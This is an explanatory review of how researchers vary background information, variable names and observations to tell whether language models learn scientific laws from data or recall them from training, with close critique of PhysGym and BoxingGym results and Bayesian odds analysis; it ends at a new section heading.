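# Varying background information to test whether language models learn from data

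## Prior knowledge, data and the basic comparison

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When someone gives a model a table of measurements and asks for the law behind them, a correct answer can come from the measurements, from what the model learned in training, or from both, and it looks the same in every case. The source matters for scientific use because a model that can only reproduce known laws is of little help in finding unknown ones. Researchers try to identify the source by changing what they tell the model about the task, changing or removing the data, and comparing the scores.

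The period of a pendulum making small swings is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. A model that sees columns headed "length" and "gravity" can write down that formula without looking at the data. If the columns are headed var_1 and var_2 instead, the physics is the same, but the model has to experiment by changing one input while holding the other fixed, observing the output, guessing a form and trying again. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) uses the pendulum to motivate a benchmark that withholds such information in stages.

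### Background, knowledge and bias

"Prior knowledge" is too loose a term for these experiments because it covers more than an evaluator can remove. *Background information* is everything the prompt contains about the task besides the data, such as a description, variable names or units. *Observations* are the data, which may be ready-made examples, measurements or results of experiments that the model chose to run. *Pretrained knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can recall when the prompt cues it. In the pendulum case, the word "length" is background information and the formula is pretrained knowledge. The *prior* is how strongly the model favours each possible answer before it sees any observations. *In-context learning* is adaptation to the examples or results in the prompt without changing the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

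A prior can also reflect *inherent bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some answers whatever the observations are. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had open models complete phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. Cai, Liu and Song (2024), in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noticed that models often treat the first column of a table as the cause of the second and the second as the cause of the third, so they shuffled the columns from run to run. Nothing in either task supported these tendencies. Observations can outweigh this kind of bias, but hiding the variable names has no effect on it.

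Hiding the names removes one cue, but the model keeps its knowledge and other cues may remain. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested this with scientific tables from nine fields. They collected the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, deleted every word that appeared in the prompt, and trained a classifier to guess the field from what was left. With all names present, the classifier gave the true field a median probability of 0.84 for one model and 0.89 for the other. With every name removed, it still gave 0.39 and 0.42, compared with 0.11 for blind guessing. The values in the tables probably reveal a lot about the field, since a column that contains "male" and "female" is recognizable without its name. "Background hidden" therefore describes only the prompt, and an evaluator has to measure the model's actual prior under that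 condition.

### Four conditions and two agents

The natural first experiment is to hide the background information and measure how far the model's score falls. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of test an ablation. A large fall doesn't prove that the model was reciting, nor does a small one prove that it was learning from the data. Two invented agents, each doing the same tasks under four conditions, show why.

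| Agent and background | With observations | Without observations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, background shown | 70 | 65 |
| Agent A, background hidden | 30 | 10 |
| Agent B, background shown | 70 | 25 |
| Agent B, background hidden | 30 | 10 |

Both agents score 70 with the background and the data, and 30 with the data alone, so an evaluator who always supplies the data can't tell them apart. With the background alone, Agent A scores 65 and Agent B scores 25, which means that adding the data raises A's score by only 5 points and B's by 45. Agent A mostly recalls its answers, while Agent B needs the data for most of what it gets right and needs the background to make sense of the data.

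The no-data baseline distinguishes the agents. It is the score an agent gets with the question and the background but no observations. Removing the background instead measures how much the background helps, not how much the model uses the data.

In the bottom row, where the background is hidden, data raise both agents' scores from 10 to 30, so Agent A can learn from data when it has nothing else. When the background is shown, data add only 5 points to Agent A's score because the names already give the answer, so the background and the data overlap. For Agent B they reinforce each other, and data add 45 points when the background is shown. The names may narrow the options to a few plausible laws, and Agent B may then use the measurements to choose among them.

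Cai and colleagues define all four of these differences formally, for tasks in which a model must work out which variables cause which. The differences are the gain from knowledge with and without data, and the gain from data with and without knowledge. Here "knowledge" means that the variables have meaningful names rather than invented ones such as "bryoto" and "nienet". They also point out that the gain from data minus the gain from knowledge is the same whether one starts from the empty condition or works back from the full one. They treat this agreement as a sign that the method is robust, which seems too generous, because it holds for any four numbers. Both calculations reduce to "data only" minus "names only", which is 30 − 65 = −35 for Agent A and 30 − 25 = 5 for Agent B.

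Their results include a real example of Agent A. On the Sachs dataset, a biological benchmark with 12 variables and 20 known causal links, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score (1 means every link found and none invented) of 0.53 with names and data, 0.47 with names only, 0.09 with data only and 0.05 with neither. Hiding the names lowered the score by 0.44, and hiding the data lowered it by 0.06. Scores varied by about 0.2 across 15 column orders, so a gain of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from no gain. On four of the nine datasets, the model's average score was higher without the data. On a dataset about cement, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.73 with neither names nor data and 0.12 with data alone, so evaluators who assume the score with neither equals chance, without measuring it, can be badly wrong.

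GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so its trouble with raw numbers is mostly of historical interest. Ma and colleagues filled the same four cells with five much newer models, asking them to predict a quantity from the other columns of a table. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, and negative for doing worse than that. The median across 20 datasets was 0.346 with names and five examples, 0.003 with five examples only, −0.335 with names only and −13.4 with neither. This looks like Agent B, since names alone were useless for exact prediction, five examples without names were hardly better than guessing the average, and names and examples together did much better.

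The −13.4 also shows why subtracting one cell from another can be misleading. The five examples improve the score by 13.4 points without names and by 0.68 with them, but most of the larger gain comes from learning the scale of the numbers. With neither names nor examples, a model cannot know whether the answer is near 0.01 or near a million, so its errors are enormous. Differences between cells are much easier to interpret on a score with a floor, such as the percentage of correct answers.

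The table of agents also leaves out how many observations "with observations" means. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, names added 0.343 to the median R² at five examples but only 0.04 at a hundred. A single four-cell table shows results for only one quantity of data. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *BoxingGym*. In their simulated science experiments, they run models with and without prior information in the prompt and, for one model in three settings, plot the error as observations accumulate. Interpreting such curves requires an account of how a prior and data ought to combine.

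### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account. It is simplest for two competing hypotheses and with odds in place of probabilities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before seeing the data. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. The posterior odds are how much more probable a rational observer should consider the first hypothesis than the second after seeing the data.

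Suppose the names in a task make one relation nine times as probable as another, so the odds are 9 to 1. The examples follow the second relation, and each one halves the odds, so three examples bring them to 9 to 8. With neutral labels, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same three examples bring them to 1 to 8. An observer who saw the names still slightly favours the relation they suggest, while one who saw neutral labels is fairly sure of the other. The examples changed both observers' odds by the same factor of eight, but if each observer must give a single answer, the one who saw the names appears to have ignored the data.

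With the prior raised to 1,000 to 1, the table gives the probability of the relation that the names suggest, after various numbers of contradicting examples.

| Contradicting examples | Prior 1 to 1 | Prior 9 to 1 | Prior 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 11% | 53% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 12% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 11% |

After three examples, the observer with the strong prior has gone from 99.9% to 99.2%, which in any ordinary test looks like ignoring the data. This observer needs ten examples to reach even odds, and thirteen to reach the point the neutral observer reached after three. An evaluator who stopped after five would wrongly conclude that the observations had no effect.

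Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the log-odds after k contradicting examples are a − kb, a straight line. Its intercept a is the log of the prior odds. Its steepness b is the sensitivity to data, the amount each example subtracts from the log-odds. With logarithms to base 2, each example in the table subtracts exactly 1, and the lines start at 0, about 3.2 and about 10. An observer who is deaf to the data has b = 0. After three examples, a deaf observer with a prior of 9 to 1 and a responsive one with a prior of 1,000 to 1 give the same answer. Only more examples, or the probabilities behind the answer, can distinguish them.

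Ma and colleagues fitted this line to real models. They built tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles, such as the width and depth of a beam, and then added examples computed with the roles exchanged. For Claude Opus 4.5, the fitted prior for the relation implied by the names was 0.90, the same 9 to 1 odds as above, and each contradicting example reduced those odds by a factor of 1.35. Five examples bring the odds down to about 2 to 1, and after eight they favour the exchanged relation. In four of the five models, the names changed the intercept with no detectable effect on the slope, which is consistent with names acting as a prior. The fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, moved towards the examples faster with names than without.

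The fitted values suggest that a model with a strong prior can still respond strongly to data. Gemini 3 Flash had the strongest prior of the five models, 0.92, and a factor of 1.52 per example. Qwen3.5-397B had a prior of 0.72 and a factor of 1.22. Their prior odds differ by more than a factor of four, yet Gemini 3 Flash would switch on the sixth contradicting example and Qwen3.5-397B on the fifth. These switching points are rough, since the priors and factors are medians over 12 tasks. Counting only the examples each model needs before it switches would make the two look nearly alike and hide the differences in their priors and in how much they respond to each example.

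A model that responds strongly to evidence can still give inaccurate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how the probability that models assign to a hypothesis changes as they see successive pieces of evidence. It reports the starting probability and the cumulative change in log-odds separately, so that a model gets no credit for responsiveness merely because it had the right answer at the outset. The most responsive model, Qwen3 without its thinking mode, also had the worst Brier score, which measures the squared difference between stated probabilities and actual outcomes.

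Real curves depart from the straight line in a way that makes models with strong priors look even less responsive to data. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models log-odds as an initial scepticism plus evidence that grows more slowly than the length of the context, so later examples count for less than early ones. In the worked example, if evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples and the first still halved the odds, a prior of 9 to 1 would need about ten examples to reach an even bet, and a prior of 1,000 to 1 would need about a hundred. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and describes the typical result, which is that behaviour changes slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as examples accumulate. The right-hand column of the table has the same shape. Three examples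 barely change a probability of 99.9%, but near the even point three examples lower it from 49% to 11%. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore come from a belief that was already shifting with each earlier example.

The slope is also less fixed than the line suggests. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5, but one more head moves the prediction to 0.60 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the content of a belief, and define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth. They showed nine open-weight models 64 tosses, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far the prediction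 moved. An ideal observer would treat the list and the count as the same evidence, with a weight of 64 tosses. Across the models, the list had a weight of 20 to 53 and the count 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the counts in their reasoning, both forms had a weight of 58 to 67.

This result complicates a four-cell comparison. If the version with background summarises the data and the version without it lists them, the apparent sensitivity to data may change for reasons unrelated to background knowledge, so the observations need to keep the same form in every condition.

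### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

So far Bayes' rule has served as a standard of comparison. One theory also holds that language models apply something like this rule whenever they learn from a prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the idea to Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

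In their account every training document has a hidden concept behind it. Short biographies, for instance, tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Now give it a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". No ordinary document reads like this, but the same inference still works: the examples point to the name-and-nationality concept, and under that concept "Polish" is the likely next word. Formally, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

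p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one behaves like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles below zero, the relative weights of the wrong concepts shrink exponentially as n grows, and the right concept ends up with nearly all the weight. If each example halves a wrong concept's relative weight, for instance, r = −ln 2.

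Xie and colleagues prove this for an artificial setting in which the text is generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those behind the training documents, and that it differs from the others by more than the disturbance introduced by the odd format of prompts. They also trained small models on synthetic data of this kind, and in-context learning emerged. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly notes that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

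If the theory is even roughly right, it is harder to say whether a model learned an answer from data or brought it from training, because training supplies the candidate hypotheses and the data determine which one the model selects. A model that finds the law linking var_1 and var_2 from experiments may still be selecting it from laws it met in textbooks. The tests can establish whether the observations determined the selection, but not that the model started from nothing. The proof also offers no guarantee for a concept outside the training family.

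Where one draws the line between prior and evidence also matters. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) treats the pretrained model as the prior, the whole prompt as new evidence, and the probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the posterior. An evaluator who varies background information has to divide the prompt, counting names and descriptions as part of the prior and only the observations as evidence. Both divisions are legitimate, but the claim that a model "follows its prior" means something different under each.

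In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reject the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They test a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the learner imagines further data drawn from its current beliefs and averages the predictions it would then make, the average should equal its current prediction. In three experiments, they found violations of this property, and uncertainty that did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

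Gupta and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from their coin-flip experiments. Their models missed the ideal answer mostly because they started from poor priors, not because they updated badly, which corresponds to a bad intercept and a reasonable slope. However, the best fit required the models to discount older flips, which makes them sensitive to order. That is already a departure from the ideal that Falck and colleagues test, so the two results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. The dispute matters less for testing models than it might seem, because intercept and slope usefully describe behaviour whether or not anything inside the model computes a posterior.

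### Relying on a sound prior

A model that takes its answer from the variable names is often doing the sensible thing, though an evaluator may feel that it cheated. If the names point to the right relation in nine tasks out of ten, the earlier prior of 9 to 1 is accurate. After three contradicting examples, the odds are 9 to 8, which still favors the relation that the names suggest. A model that switched after the first contradicting example would look more attentive to data but would be wrong more often.

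The beam tasks support this. When every example had equal width and depth, the data could not reveal which input mattered more, and the names were the only guide. In that condition Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the strongest prior, had a typical error of 17%, against 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the weakest. But a strong prior can do harm in the case scientists care about most. Ma and colleagues point out that new observations in research are often few and often depart from established knowledge, and a model with a strong prior may discount them. The four-cell comparison identifies where a model's answers come from, but whether heavy reliance on background is a fault depends on how reliable that background is in the work the model will do.

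## Removing the task description step by step

Evaluators can find out which parts of a task description help a model by removing background information in stages and measuring the score after each stage. PhysGym, the benchmark behind the pendulum example, works this way. Chen and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They took 97 problems from PHYBench, a collection of physics questions whose answers are formulas, and turned each into a simulation on which a model can experiment. Of these problems, 39 are about mechanics and 31 about electricity, and the average problem has 4.7 input variables.

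The model has to find the equation that links the inputs to one output. In every turn it sees all earlier results and returns a list of new experiments, its current formula and a flag for requesting a test of that formula. It can run up to 100 experiments and, while experimenting, use one oracle test, which reports how well the formula fits and whether it is equivalent to the true equation. A task counts as solved if either an algebra program or a language model judge finds the formula equivalent to the true equation, so a formula that predicts well but has the wrong form does not count.

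| Level | Problem description | Variable descriptions | Variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shown | shown | shown |
| 2 | hidden | shown | shown |
| 3 | hidden | hidden | shown |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The three ingredients can be combined in eight ways, and the experiments use four. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 therefore measures how much the names help when the model has no other background information. Names may help much less alongside a full description. The model can also experiment at every level, so PhysGym has no baseline without data, which matters a lot for interpreting its results.

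### One problem at four levels

Problem 409 asks for the electric charge on a flat surface that would produce a field of a given shape. The answer is

σ = 2ε₀E₀a / √(a² − r²)

where ε₀ is a constant of nature, E₀ is the field strength near the centre, a is a length that sets the shape of the field, and r is the distance from the centre. Chen and colleagues describe what Gemini 2.5 Flash did with this problem at each level.

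At Level 1, the model had the full text and reached the right formula by working through the physics. Its visible reasoning was repetitive and skipped several steps of the reference solution.

At Level 2, the model no longer had the text but still had the meaning and unit of each variable. It found that ε₀E₀ has the unit of the answer, guessed that the setting was a conducting disk, and wrote down ε₀E₀a / √(a² − r²) before running any experiments. The formula lacked only a factor of 2, which one measurement can supply. This run counts as a success in interactive discovery, but the data contributed very little.

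At Level 3 only the symbols remained, and every model failed, including the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 20 observations, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed (8/√3)·ε₀E₀·√(0.2r/a + 0.15). Most of the failed proposals were a constant times ε₀E₀ times some function of the ratio of a to r. The true formula also has this form, since dividing its numerator and denominator by a gives 2ε₀E₀ / √(1 − (r/a)²). Chen and colleagues suspect that the variable names biased the models towards this form. If they did, they led the models to the right structure, but the models still failed to find the function of r/a.

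The formula suggests why. It agrees exactly with the true one at r/a = 1/4 and r/a = 1/2, but is 42% too low at r/a = 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash had probably tried very few ratios, and many curves pass through the same two points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed formula likewise agrees exactly with the true one at r/a = 1/3 and r/a = 1/2. Chen and colleagues say that the formulas from Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini fit the data very well, with a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁷. But an error that small may not show a good fit, because ε₀ is only about 9 × 10⁻¹². If the models set ε₀ to its real value, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did at Level 2, the outputs were so small that even a formula that always returns zero could have had an error below 10⁻¹⁷. The o4-mini formula is 8% too high at r/a = 1/2.

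At Level 4 the inputs were called var_1 to var_4. After 16 observations, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed 2·var_3 / √(var_3² − 1), which is the true formula with the other three inputs set to 1. It had apparently varied only one input, worked out its effect correctly and stopped. When Chen and colleagues let it continue to 26 observations, it found the complete equation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed only 14. The main results count Gemini 2.5 Flash as failing at this level, but it failed mostly because it stopped with 84 experiments left. Of the four runs, this one shows the clearest learning from data.

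### Success rates

| Model | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tasks solved | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Experiments | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| o4-mini | Tasks solved | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| o4-mini | Experiments | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks solved | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Experiments | 7.5 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 10.9 |

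The experiment counts are averages over successful runs only. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini ran as reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without a reasoning mode.

For the two reasoning models, removing the problem description caused the largest drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 16 fewer tasks and o4-mini 21 fewer, compared with 5 and 4 fewer when the names were removed at the last step. One would expect this if the models solved many Level 1 tasks by deduction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that at Level 1 a model can in theory derive the answer entirely from the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from 64 solved tasks to 30 therefore combines the loss of derivations that never needed data with whatever difficulty the model has in learning from measurements. Running Level 1 with no experiments would separate the two effects. Without that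 run, an evaluator can't tell whether a model resembles Agent A or Agent B from the earlier example.

The size of the fall in score can be a misleading measure of how well a model learns from data. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at Levels 1 and 2 and did about as well at Levels 3 and 4, so its score fell further as the background information was removed. Ranking the models by the size of the fall would put Gemini 2.5 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a better interpretation is that it was better at physics and no worse at learning from data.

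Removing the names made little difference on problems with four to six inputs but caused a substantial drop in performance on those with seven to nine. With ten or more inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved tasks only at Level 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that models depend on prior knowledge in complex environments because they can't design effective experiments. That may be right, but a derivation also saves the most work on long problems with many inputs, so the same pattern would appear if the models designed experiments reasonably well but faced a much harder search.

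Background can also help by telling a model which values to try. In problem 310, light hits a moving mirror, and the task is to find the mirror's final speed. The effect of the light depends on 2E/(mc²), where E is its energy, m is the mirror's mass and c is the speed of light. Since c² is about 9 × 10¹⁶, one joule of light has no noticeable effect on a one-kilogram mirror. At Level 2, Gemini chose ordinary values, saw the final speed equal the initial speed every time, and never abandoned the hypothesis that the two were equal. Its data contained almost no information about the answer, and it needed physics to know to try enormous values. The models solved this problem only at Level 1. A person who saw only var_1, var_2 and var_3 would probably have made the same mistake as Gemini.

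### Problems solved only with less information

Chen and colleagues found some problems that a model solved with less of the task description but not with more. It solved four at Levels 1, 2 and 4 but not at 3, three only at 1 and 4, and three at 2, 3 and 4 but not at 1. Chen and colleagues infer "a fundamental limitation" in how consistently current models use prior knowledge.

Chance alone could produce many such cases. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the output, and the results give only one outcome per problem and level. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem at each of the four levels. Of the sixteen possible patterns of success and failure, eleven include a failure at one level and a success at another with less information. Only repeated runs of the same problem can show that the extra information did harm.

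The most striking case is problem 716, about a charged ball in a rotating tube. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved it at Levels 3 and 4 but failed at Levels 1 and 2, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the description impaired performance. The true answer is 4√(13/23) times √(kqQ/(mL³)), where the coefficient 4√(13/23) is 3.00724. The failed answers they print come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both have the right expression under the root, but the coefficient is 3 at Level 1 and 3.0072 at Level 2. The Level 2 coefficient is off by about one part in 80,000, so the answer is wrong under the rule that formulas must be equivalent, though it would be excellent by almost any measure of prediction. Chen and colleagues also observe that the model chose realistic values for its experiments, such as charges of a millionth of a coulomb, and explored a narrower range than it could have. The background did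 affect the model's behaviour, but the coefficient of 3.0072 makes it doubtful that the narrow range kept the model from learning the law.

### Experiment and hypothesis counts as signs of learning

Chen and colleagues also count the experiments each model ran before answering. They treat this number as a proxy for "epistemic engagement" and regard a model as more scientific if it experiments more when given less information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini fit this description, roughly doubling or nearly tripling their experiments between Level 1 and Level 4.

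The count shows that a model asked for more data, but not that the data changed its answer. The prompt tells the model to return new experiments in every turn, even when it is already confident and asks for its formula to be tested, so some experiments come after the model has settled on a formula. The averages also cover only successful runs, so they compare different sets of tasks. The 27 tasks that o4-mini solved at Level 4 are presumably easier than the 61 it solved at Level 1, and a fair comparison would use tasks solved at both levels.

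Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not increase its number of experiments in the same way. The average number of distinct formulas in its successful runs fell from 2.00 at Level 1 to 1.17 at Level 4. Chen and colleagues conclude that when information is limited, Claude's success depends little on its observations and that it relies "heavily on its inherent biases".

The evidence for this is thin. Claude solved 12 tasks at Level 4, averaging 1.17 formulas and 2.33 turns per task, or 14 formulas in 28 turns. It apparently wrote no formula in half of its turns, which the prompt allows when the data are too scarce. At Level 1 it averaged 2.36 turns and 2.36 formulas, so it offered a formula in every turn, including the first, when it had no data. A natural interpretation is that with full background Claude proposed a formula at once and revised it, while without background it waited for results and then usually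 got the formula right the first time. If so, a low count of hypotheses is a sign of learning from data.

The other two models show the same shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a formula in every turn of its successful Level 1 runs and in about two thirds of turns at Level 4, while o4-mini went from nearly every turn to fewer than half. The average number of distinct formulas for o4-mini also fell, from 1.72 to 1.52, but this is not taken as evidence that it ignored its observations.

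It's also hard to see how inherent bias could produce the 12 successes. At Level 4 a model has to give an equation equivalent to the true one, with var_1, var_2 and the other inputs in the right places. A preference for simple products and ratios would narrow the search, but it could rarely place several unlabelled inputs correctly without data. These 12 answers are some of the best evidence in the table that Claude used its observations. Further evidence is that Claude's formulas fit its own data worse as it received more background. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that Claude anchored too heavily on prior information, which is plausible for Levels 1 and 2. But the same trend implies that Claude's formulas followed the data more closely at Level 4, where the claim about inherent biases is supposed to apply.

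Claude's low scores may have simpler explanations than inherent bias. It had a limit of 5,000 tokens, against 50,000 for the other two models, and it had to do its algebra and curve fitting in text. These constraints would hurt most on tasks that can only be solved by long calculation. Claude's scores across the levels are also only weak evidence of a distinctive pattern. It solved 22, 20 and 21 tasks at the first three levels. The drop to 12 is larger, but it is only about 1.7 standard errors if the levels are treated as separate samples, so it might not appear in a repeat of the experiment. A more direct test for inherent bias would be to ask Claude for its formula before it sees any results and again after it sees results that contradict that formula.

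### BoxingGym with and without the domain

Unlike PhysGym, BoxingGym also tests the agent's predictions before it has seen any data. Gandhi and colleagues built ten simulated environments from real scientific models, such as the growth of dugongs (large marine mammals), the spread of a disease and people's choices between money now and more money later. The agent chooses and runs ten experiments, and must predict new outcomes after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 of them. In the money environment, the prompt with background information describes the task as observing how people balance immediate and delayed rewards, while the prompt without it mentions only that the agent receives three values.

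They tested six models, including GPT-4o and the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and report that after ten experiments the models often predicted better without background information. They attribute some of these cases to strong assumptions that the model did not revise. For example, in an environment where hidden sources emit a signal, a model might assume that the signal fades symmetrically around the origin and keep that assumption after more measurements. In other environments, such as the choices between rewards, they say that the model overfitted, meaning that it relied too heavily on a few observations.

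The table, taken from their full results, gives GPT-4o's errors in the eight prediction tasks that have both versions. Lower is better, and always predicting the average gives an error of 0.

| Task | Background, no data | Background, 10 experiments | No background, no data | No background, 10 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between rewards | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Signal strength | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
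| Spread of a disease | 0.54 | −1.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Students' test answers | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Dugong growth | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Peregrine population | 1.95 | −0.57 | 1.30 | −0.65 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | 0.75 | −0.42 |

After ten experiments, GPT-4o did better without background in three tasks, better with it in three, and about equally well in two. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation across five runs. For example, the errors for signal strength are 0.59 and 0.86, with standard errors of about 0.5. For this model, at least, it is fairer to say that background made no consistent difference than that it hurt performance.

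Gandhi and colleagues use two environments, signals and choices between rewards, to explain the harm from background information, but GPT-4o ended with a lower error in both when it had background. The table also helps to separate their two explanations, that a model keeps its assumptions despite the data and that it overfits. A model that ignored the data would keep roughly the error it started with. With background, GPT-4o's error rose from 0.32 to 0.87 for choices between rewards and from 0.04 to 0.36 for survival after mastectomy. The data made its predictions worse, which fits overfitting much better. Where a model did keep a wrong assumption, ten observations may also be too few to tell whether it ignored the data or had a strong prior.

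When the data helped, they often helped a lot. In the peregrine task, GPT-4o's first guesses had an error of 1.95 with the description and 1.30 without it, and ten experiments removed nearly all of the difference. The starting scores show that the description gave the model a bad prior, which the observations then corrected. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would miss this and conclude that the background was irrelevant.

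### Why the two benchmarks disagree

More background nearly always raises the average score in PhysGym, but often doesn't in BoxingGym. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks give different information as background. A PhysGym description usually determines the answer. A BoxingGym description identifies the field and suggests a general kind of law, but the simulator draws values such as the growth rate or discount rate at random, and the agent can only learn them from noisy observations.

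The difference in scoring has the same effect. PhysGym requires a formula equivalent to the correct one, and knowing the physics helps a lot in finding it. BoxingGym scores numerical predictions, which a model can often make fairly well by interpolating between nearby observations without knowing the law. The formula with the coefficient 3.0072 in problem 716 would have scored almost perfectly under BoxingGym's rule.

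The models also had different token limits. In BoxingGym, ordinary models were limited to 512 tokens and reasoning models to 1,024, which leaves little room to derive consequences from a description. In PhysGym, the models that gained most from background information were reasoning models with 50,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one model in both studies, gained almost nothing from descriptions in PhysGym once it had the variable names, so the two benchmarks agree more on this point than their main results suggest. A proper test of these explanations would run one model on both benchmarks with the same token limit, which no published study appears to have done.

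### Newer models

These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. PhysGym seems to have no published results for any model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. BoxingGym has been used more, but not to compare performance with different amounts of background information.

In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on five BoxingGym environments, withholding the descriptions and replacing the variable names. In one experiment they gave it 20 observations and a list of 12 possible equations that always included the true one. On BoxingGym tasks, the model chose the true equation in 5 of 27 runs. A numerical procedure that fitted every candidate and picked the one that made the data most probable was correct in 17 of 27. The observations therefore contained much information that the model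 did not extract by reading them.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on two other benchmarks. It chose correctly in 89 of 90 runs on ChemBench, a set of tasks about the speed of chemical reactions, and in 63 of 70 on NewtonBench, which uses altered physical laws. The numerical procedure scored 87 and 55. The model could have done well on ChemBench without learning from the data, because it had proposed the other 11 equations on the list itself, and the true one is often a textbook law that it could recognise by its shape, whatever the variables are called. Asking it to choose from the same list with no observations would test this. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the NewtonBench result, because the familiar law there is not the true one.

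In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) also ran BoxingGym, using Claude Opus 4.7 and including the domain description. Yuh and colleagues left the description out, but comparing the two sets of results would not measure the effect of background, because the studies also use different models, different procedures for choosing experiments and different ways of fitting equations.

Recent models still have difficulty finding the form of a law when nobody supplies it. In *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), nine models had to work out the equations behind 80 simulated systems, and they solved between 21% and 60%. In 55% of the failures, the experiments the agent had run would have been enough to determine the coefficients if it had known the true form. The agents also tended to prefer revisions that fitted the existing data better over ones that predicted better, which is the mistake in the Level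 3 formulas for problem 409. Agents that had a correct program for one system solved a related system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. Some of the agents had discovered the first program themselves, so part of the gap may reflect stronger agents or easier systems.

Two other studies remove information from the tasks given to newer models, with opposite results. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) asks Claude Opus 5 to build simple predictive models for published studies, at eight levels that provide less and less information. The median score was 0.88 with the full paper and all the data, 0.82 once the paper's text was removed, and 0.17 once the training data was removed too. Performance depended mostly on the data, at least when the text was already missing. The levels always remove the text first, so the study doesn't measure how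 well the model would have done with the paper but no data.

*TraceBench* (2026) starts with the complete task, finding the root cause of a disturbance in a set of time series, and removes each ingredient separately. Removing the domain description lowered average accuracy by 28 to 32 points for GPT-5.5 and by 20 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while removing the labelled examples changed performance little. Without the description, the agents used more tokens in three of four cases, much as the PhysGym models ran more experiments, but their accuracy still fell. The prompt always included the time series to be diagnosed, so the small effect of removing the examples means only that, given a good description, the agents did not need to see other cases with the answers attached.

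## Removing, shuffling and swapping variable names

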